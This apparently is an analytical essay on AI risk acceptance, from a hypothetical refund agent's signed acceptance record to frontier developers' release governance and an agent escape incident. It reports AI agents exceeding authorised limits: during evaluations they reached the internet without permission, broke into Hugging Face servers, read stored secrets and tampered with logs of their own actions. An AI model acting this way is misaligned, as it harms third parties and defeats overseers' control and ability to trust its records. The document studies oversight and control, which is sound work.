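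An acceptance should have an expiry date. Kovrr criticises fixed review dates on the grounds that nobody will remember the context after 90 days. It prefers to review an agent when it gains a new tool, data source or use, but this works only if somebody notices the change. In *Agent Evaluation Series*, a presentation for users of Microsoft's Dynamics 365 business software, Sinha, Yildirim and Singh (2026) warn that an agent's quality can decline without anyone noticing as suppliers update models and customers use it differently. An expiry date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change. It is most effective if the agent's payment login stops working that day.

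Triggers for an earlier review, such as a new model or a serious incident, are still useful, but staff will avoid the process if every minor edit leads to a long review. Kovrr warns that teams facing a six-week approval may describe their agents as scripts and never submit them, though it gives no figures on how often this happens.

The loss limit allows a shorter review after some changes. If the vendor replaces the refund agent's model, the retailer still can't lose more than $10,000 a month, so the team can pause the agent, repeat the 300 tests and ask the head of refunds to decide again, perhaps within a day. Raising the cap to $100 would change the loss limit, so the head of refunds would need to sign a new record.

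### An acceptance record for the refund agent

The World Economic Forum proposes a seven-part record for each deployment: the agent's purpose, setting, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and approvals. Sinha and colleagues add that the record should show who accepts the remaining risk, on what conditions, and what was not tested. The invented record below follows both suggestions and adds a space for dissent.

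| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Let the refund agent pay without a clerk's approval in 200 randomly chosen cases a month, for two months |
| System | The exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions in configuration 14; any other version needs a new decision |
| Tested | 300 ordinary cases with no severe failure, checked against payment records; hostile tests of the payment limits and database barrier; a practice shutdown, which took four minutes |
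| Not tested | Conversations with real customers; error rates below about 1%; missing-parcel disputes, apart from three cases |
| Exception to the criteria | The retailer requires fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 cases, and the tests do not show this |
| Remaining risk to the retailer | At most $10,000 a month and $20,000 in total if every payment is wrong; about four wrong refunds, costing up to $200, if the error rate is 1% |
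| Remaining risk to customers | A confusing message, or a delay of up to one working day |
| Limits outside the agent | $50 per refund; one refund per order; ten payments a day and 200 a month; no new payments until a clerk has checked the previous day's |
| Permissions removed | Reading other customers' records; changing accounts; refusing a refund; keeping memory between conversations |
| Notice to customers | A message before the chat starts, with the choice of a clerk |
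| Legal advice | The retailer's lawyer advised on 9 October 2026 that the trial is lawful, including the transfer of order data to the model's vendor |
| Signatory | Anna Reid, head of customer refunds, who can write off $25,000 a month; losses come out of her budget |
| Dissent | Tom Okafor, head of fraud prevention, wants clerks to observe the agent first because three missing-parcel tests are too few. Reid is going ahead because the $20,000 limit holds even if the agent gets every such case wrong |
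| Stop at once if | The agent makes one wrong refund, discloses any customer's data or exceeds a limit |
| Review early if | Anyone changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or group of customers |
| Signed and expires | Signed 12 October 2026; starts 19 October; expires 18 December, when the agent's payment login stops working |

The daily limit reduces the likely loss further. The agent can pay out at most $500 before a clerk checks its work, so if the clerk notices the first wrong refund, Reid can stop the trial with most of the $10,000 unspent. But a clerk can miss a wrong refund, so she should sign only if she can accept losing the full $20,000.

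Okafor's objection is useful even though Reid overruled it. If the trial goes wrong because of a missing-parcel dispute, nobody can claim the problem was unforeseeable. The objection also shows what would have to change before a larger release. Reid's answer depends on the $20,000 limit, so it wouldn't justify letting the agent handle all 20,000 cases.

Reid is approving the trial as a temporary exception because the possible loss is small, and the record should make this clear to whoever decides on the next release. The approval doesn't mean that the agent meets the retailer's criterion for wrong refunds, and a trial of 400 cases is too small to show that it does.

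### How acceptances go wrong

Approval by committee often weakens a risk acceptance. If eight people approve the refund agent, each can assume that somebody else has checked the payment limits. Kovrr recommends that committees advise but that one individual has to sign. PwC Singapore divides the work in a similar way for an agent that drafts internal reports, according to its case study for IMDA. A risk team advises on controls, developers maintain the agent and users check each draft, but the owner of the use case is accountable for using the agent responsibly, so it is clear whom to ask if the agent proves unsuitable.

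Blanket wording can make even a single signature meaningless. A form that accepts "all remaining risks of the AI system" sets no limit that the agent could exceed. A job description can be too broad in the same way. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a hypothetical agent permitted to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, it also reads customers' purchase histories, compares their bills and searches complaint logs. Its login allows all of this, but nobody approved it as part of drafting a reply. ISACA therefore recommends monitoring what an agent does with its access as well as what access it has. The list of removed permissions in Reid's record settles some questions about what the agent may do beforehand.

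Staff can also widen an agent's permissions after somebody has signed the risk acceptance. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent, and an attacker who takes over one minor tool can then alter contracts and approve payments, even though nobody made an obviously reckless decision.

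For the refund agent, somebody might raise the cap to $100 before Christmas and later increase the volume to 1,000 cases a month. Together, these modest-looking changes would raise the possible loss from $10,000 to $100,000 a month, while the record would still show $10,000. To prevent this, the retailer can make the payment system require the number of a new signed record before anyone can raise a limit.

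Renewal can become a habit, as NASA's repeated waivers did before the Challenger disaster. After five renewals, the two-month trial would have lasted a year and the possible loss would have reached $120,000, which Reid might never have accepted in a single decision. Each renewal should therefore show the total so far, restate the original criterion and include new evidence beyond a lack of problems in so few cases.

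In the worst case, the form confirms a decision that somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases of this kind "paper safety", and a risk acceptance can easily become the same thing. Kovrr suggests asking whether the organisation has ever refused an agent, which is useful, but a perfect approval rate could also mean that teams fix problems before they apply. It is probably more informative to ask whether the signatory has ever lowered a limit, removed a permission or delayed a launch.

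### Current guidance and survey evidence

Joint government guidance for organisations that use agents supports strict limits more clearly than it supports signed risk acceptances. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance with Australia on 1 May. The US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote it. The agencies advise organisations to expand an agent's access in stages and to define in their policies who owns the agent's risks.

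They also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and the refund agent may not qualify. A $50 refund is low-risk, but the agent reads names, addresses and purchases. The retailer could argue that one customer's order is not very sensitive. A pharmacy would find that harder to argue, because an order might reveal an illness, so it should probably keep its clerks even if it could lose equally little in refunds.

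Singapore's digital ministry launched the first version of IMDA's framework in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA accepts in the framework that some risk will always remain and asks each organisation to judge whether that risk is tolerable. This leaves room for a signed acceptance, but the organisation has to decide for itself how much loss it can tolerate.

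The World Economic Forum's playbook, written with the consultancy Capgemini, is stricter about evidence. An agent must meet the test thresholds for its level of risk before it goes live, and if it doesn't, the team goes back to earlier steps. Reid's exception would not pass if the threshold were 1 wrong refund in 10,000. It might pass if the retailer set a less strict threshold for small trials, but the retailer would have to set it before testing.

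Sinha and colleagues allow a conditional release in which somebody accepts the risk from gaps in the evidence. Kovrr goes further, saying that approval with a narrower scope should be the normal outcome. Companies that sell agents, or software for managing them, benefit when customers approve agents, so their support for conditional approval is weak evidence that it is safe. Their advice does agree with the governments' advice on restricting what an agent can do while its behaviour is uncertain.

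There is less evidence about what organisations do in practice. ISACA cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 383 IT and security professionals in which fewer than 25% of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities, the accounts that agents use to log in. The security company Oasis Security commissioned the survey, and ISACA doesn't give its date. The result concerns accounts, so it doesn't show how many organisations sign risk acceptances or how well these work.

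It does suggest a practical problem with relying on an expiry date. If the retailer has no procedure for removing an agent's account, the refund agent may still be paying customers on 19 December, the day after Reid's acceptance expires. She should ask to see somebody disable the account before she signs.

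## How AI developers decide on releases

Anna Reid can sign off on a trial of the refund agent because the payment system limits her loss to $20,000. A developer that releases a new model has no such limit, since it can't know what its customers will connect the model to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Senior managers make the final judgement at all three companies, but the companies differ in what evidence the managers must see first and who can stop them.

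### OpenAI's thresholds and the people behind them

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks AI abilities that could lead to severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and research that speeds up AI development. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of flaws that attackers could use. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

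Under its framework, OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The thresholds cover only capability, so somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are enough. The framework doesn't define "sufficiently" numerically, so two managers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions from the same results.

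OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Its earlier *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It adds two kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

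OpenAI's clearest rule on residual risk, set out in the governance framework, is that it doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring that risk down. OpenAI also treats a test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting might draw out more. As a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

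OpenAI doesn't treat doubts about the safeguards in a comparable way. It gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk or for the safety margin it promises to include. It sorts abilities into three tiers, but no tier automatically blocks a release. So although a model's category depends on the evidence, management decides how much risk is acceptable within that category.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders at OpenAI, reviews the safeguards before the company decides on a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving the release, running more tests or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership can reject this advice. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk.

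OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its board, oversees the company's release decisions. *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* (Quartz, 2024) reported that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. This power is stronger than a right to be consulted, but it is hard to know how the board would fare in a serious dispute. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

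OpenAI assigns legal responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. A regulator can take action against a company, but an outsider can't tell from this who accepted the risk of a particular model.

### Safety cases before training continues

An agent that learns by using real tools can cause harm long before anyone considers releasing it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warns that risks now emerge during development, and that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. AISI wants to help companies agree on better practices but isn't trying to make them compulsory.

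Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had proposed a safety check that would come before the release decision, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, so the documentation it asks for now may fall short of a safety case.

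The proposed review is demanding all the same. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, it works like this:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers the training itself, the containment of the model and live monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
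3. Senior leaders, including research heads, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI pauses all the affected runs.

The leader of a training run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their handling of both counts in performance reviews. The board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically, just as the agent stops if Reid's acceptance expires and nobody makes a decision.

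The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should also track how often models recognise tests and set levels that block further progress. They should keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, presumably because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide what it is doing.

A dissent report is a good answer to Leveson's complaint that people who write safety cases look only for confirmation. But it depends on employees who are willing to embarrass their colleagues, and they may worry about their careers. OpenAI also limits the guidelines to reinforcement learning, so they don't govern internal use or public release. Formally, one senior reviewer can stop a training run, while release decisions go to leaders who can overrule their safety advisers. One possible reason is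 that a paused run can resume the next day, so a mistaken veto does less harm. But a release exposes far more people, and caution about one's own judgment seems at least as valuable there.

### From the sandbox to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the whole path to release in three stages:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without live internet access.
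- **Internal deployment:** employees use the model for practical work.
- **External deployment:** people and organisations outside OpenAI can use it.

At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

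Containment offers less protection once employees start using a model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring.

OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But like AISI's quick shutdown in July, the system helps only after somebody has noticed the problem.

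At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. This is a better question than whether the model has passed a benchmark, because the answer can change when the model gets a new tool. Answering it still requires judgement. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so a model might pass a gate without the group's review.

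### Why OpenAI released one Astra and withheld another

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full cyber abilities. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. By releasing Astra, the company in effect judged its safeguards adequate.

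OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI now cites Astra as an example of a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

The kind of risk probably explains much of why OpenAI released a model in its highest category of danger but withheld the next one for failing to respect limits. OpenAI can reduce the danger of hacking help by filtering requests and choosing who gets full access, much as the retailer reduces the danger of disclosure by removing access to other customers' records. But an agent might exceed its authority when an honest user asks it to tidy up a database. A filter would not block that request, and the customer, not OpenAI, usually chooses which tools the agent can use.

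But GPT-6 Astra didn't always respect limits either, as its attacks in AISI's simulation showed, so the difference between the two models must be partly one of degree. An outsider would need both models' results on the same test, and the threshold OpenAI had set beforehand, to judge whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed criterion or managers had become more cautious. There may not have been a firm threshold, since OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

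The first decision rests on evidence that the safeguards work and on management's acceptance of whatever gets past them. The second needed less judgement, because a few clear failures are enough to refute the claim that a model stays within its authority, even though no number of successes can prove it. The second decision also shows that OpenAI's process can end in a refusal. Kovrr suggests asking whether that is possible at any release gate.

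### Anthropic's risk reports

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not provide adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that promise. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe, because the others would carry on and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

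The weakness of this argument is that the promise now lapses under the conditions that make it useful. A company far ahead of its rivals can wait, but one in a close race is under pressure to take risks, and a commitment made when there was less pressure might have restrained it. However, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure misleads anyone who relies on it, and Anthropic has at least been open about the change.

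Anthropic publishes regular risk reports in place of the pledge. These explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and estimate the overall risk. Outside experts review them in some circumstances. Of the developers' documents, these reports come closest to a written risk acceptance, because Anthropic has to describe the risk it is taking as well as the tests its models have passed.

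In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or its developer. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. The model had been on sale for five months by then, so the report justified a risk that Anthropic had already taken. Customers need such an assessment earlier, when they are deciding whether to use a model.

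Anthropic has also used stronger safeguards to make up for missing evidence. When it released Claude Opus 4, it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, so it applied the stricter set of protections as a precaution. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The board could intervene, but the rules didn't require an outsider to approve a release.

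Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the general approach in a second essay on the pace of AI development in late November 2026. He argued that the right choices can make the risks very small, though not zero. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. He also objects that a company that races to set a good example encourages others to race. They disagree largely about whether careful management can still control a model far more capable than its managers, which can't be settled from the releases so far.

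InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch it had delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Management chose to delay, and a different management could decide otherwise.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a serious risk without further safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold below each level as a safety margin. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to prepare a response before the model reaches the level itself.

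Once a model reaches a critical capability level, Google may release it only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The September 2025 version of the framework extends this review to some large internal deployments. On paper, the framework ties release to a safety case more firmly than OpenAI's guidelines do, but Google's own staff still decide what counts as adequate.

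Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, reached the early-warning alert threshold for one level of cyber ability but not the level itself. Google went ahead with the release, planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. Because the evidence supported the narrow claim that the model hadn't yet reached the dangerous level, Google didn't have to show that its safeguards would contain a model that had. It is unclear whether Google's safety case on scheming by the same model played any part in the release.

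Most of the evidence comes from inside the companies. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attacks by specialist teams, and assesses harmful content separately from advanced abilities. The distinction matters for agents because a model that refuses to write something harmful may still misuse a payment system. Kumari also describes a 13 November paper in which Anthropic warned that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

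### Promises that depend on competitors

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made commitments that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

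A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a model protects few people if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model. The argument is weaker for an agent that exceeds its authority, because a second unreliable agent adds its own accidents to those the first one causes. Measuring risk against what competitors have already released also means that standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them.

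On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits for AI developers. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. At the first threshold, they would have to show they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said it had been put at a competitive disadvantage in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Under a common standard, a cautious company wouldn't fall behind its competitors in this way.

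OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Companies can calculate perplexity with little computation during training, before they have a finished product to test.

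Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for a release gate. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Because perplexity measures ability, a developer can use it to decide when to demand more evidence of safety, but not as that evidence. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits, or what role governments would have.

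### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Both pledges followed public alarm over a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

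The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Six people for four months |
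| METR, which measures what AI agents can do | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, records of its actions and monitoring records from that run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety-case documents | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
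| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

This is more access than outside evaluators usually get. OpenAI has chosen organisations with relevant expertise, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. Apollo will study whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion, which nobody could find out by testing only the finished model.

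Assessors still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem is unlikely to welcome that. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

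Outside reviewers need time as well as access. After the July incident, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged this weakness.

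According to thezvi, Apollo's publication terms limit what OpenAI can redact. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know where evidence was missing.

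Some of the harshest criticism comes from three safety researchers who have an obvious grievance, because OpenAI dismissed them in early October. They regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's account that they broke rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Even if that is true, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor or write in a dissent report.

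A more basic gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. They also don't give any outsider the power to stop a release. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further eight-week assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. Until then, the assessors can improve the evidence OpenAI's managers see but can't show how the managers use it.

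### What the EU requires developers to record

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals directly with the reasons for a release. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. For models that could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls *systemic risk*, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must then record its reasons in a report to the EU's AI Office, including:

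- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins it used;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how it decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators contributed to the decision.

The most useful of these duties is to state when the justification would fail. If a developer wrote "This justification fails if users can bypass the cyber filter in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts", staff who found a higher rate would have a reason to reopen the decision. A general statement such as "The model is safe with its current safeguards" would not give them one. However, the Code lets developers choose how precise to be and set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could complete the record honestly and still accept more risk than the public would.

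OpenAI commits to writing such a justification. It will update its report if something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, such as further training, a new integration or a serious incident. Every six months it also considers updating the reports on its most capable models, but it may decide against an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception saves work on a model that will soon no longer be the most capable, though customers may keep using it for much longer.

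Reid's acceptance record for the refund agent names her and includes Okafor's objection, which the Code doesn't require. It also covers much smaller harms than the Code does, such as a single wrong refund, so the retailer still needs its own tests. But if the vendor can tell the retailer which conditions would invalidate the developer's justification, Reid can add them to the events that trigger an early review.

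## Accountability after an incident

Suppose that in the third week of Anna Reid's trial, the refund agent shows one customer's address to another. The retailer stops the agent, as Reid's acceptance record requires, and an investigator looks for the cause. Under the record, the agent had no permission to read other customers' data. If the database logs show that an engineer restored that permission to fix a fault, Reid never accepted this risk, and the investigator should ask how anyone could change the agent without a new decision. If nobody changed anything, the investigator should ask whether the hostile tests of the database barrier were good enough and whether Reid had any reason to doubt them.

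An investigator needs the release record to answer four questions:

- What did people know before the release, including doubts and objections?
- Who decided, and did that person have the authority to decide?
- Which limits were in force on the day of the incident, as opposed to the day of the signature?
- Who received each warning, and what did they do about it?

The investigator can't answer the last question from Reid's record, because she signed it before any warnings arrived. The retailer therefore also needs a running log of warnings and responses. An entry might record that a clerk noticed an unfamiliar address in a chat at 10:15, and that the duty manager let the agent continue because it looked like a test account. Such an entry takes a minute to write and lets the investigator judge the manager on what he knew at 10:15. Without it, people who already know about the disclosure will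 tend to think the warning was obvious.

Reid is accountable for the decision because her name is on it, but the retailer would normally be liable to the customer, since employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. Neither Reid nor the retailer can undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. A signed form doesn't reduce the harm, but the retailer could warn the customer quickly and pay for new locks, and the vendor could delete its copy of the conversation.

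### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests of their hacking ability. No customer was using the agents, but OpenAI still had to decide whether to let them run, and it had several chances to stop them. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

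| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service fail | The security team opened an incident and removed exposed credentials; OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations |
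| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–21 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the runs, found its own agents responsible and disclosed this publicly |

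The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The decision to resume testing in July was the closest thing to a release decision. The security team had repaired the faults it knew about, but by OpenAI's account nobody yet understood that the agents had a wider problem with staying inside their limits. Another team had seen evidence of that problem about six weeks earlier, in May. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. If OpenAI had kept a single record for the evaluation and required whoever restarted it to read that record, the May observation might have reached the people who needed it.

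The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June are harder to judge. If they saw dozens of similar alerts a week and most were harmless, their decision may have been reasonable. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but only with hindsight. However, NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. If the researchers held that view before the attack, OpenAI did not need hindsight to recognise the gap in monitoring.

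OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their report covers the attack but not the sighting in May, the alert in June or the decisions made before the attack. For those, the public has to rely on OpenAI's published account, which refers to teams and leaders but doesn't name the person who approved the restart. Naming on-call staff in public would probably be unfair to them, but a board or a regulator should be able to find out who made the decision.

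METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents also made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. An investigator can't trust a log that the agent was able to edit, so the retailer should keep the refund agent's payment records and conversation logs in a system the agent can't access.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The main claim in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while telling the public it kept such tests under strict control.

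No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The latest report, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, covers Bonta's newsletter of the following Sunday and mentions no ruling or court reply from OpenAI.

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control and how many tests it ran. An agent that opened one forbidden web page might count the same as the agents that broke into Hugging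 Face.

Both legal claims rest on laws that apply to any business. California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. To support this second claim, the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

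Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on how precisely a court describes it. Probably nobody at OpenAI predicted the particular series of flaws that the agents exploited. But American courts often ask only whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and the state points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are different accusations, because the company must have known about any signs it ignored but may only have been careless if it missed them.

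The nuisance claim looks more difficult because the state has to connect a break-in at one company to a danger for the wider public. The state argues that any product that relies on a computer system or the internet could be at risk in a future incident. OpenAI could answer that a possible future attack is not a present nuisance.

The two sides also describe the discovery differently. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators made the connection the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. Emails and alert logs should settle this, provided OpenAI has kept them and hands them over. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages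 to outsiders.

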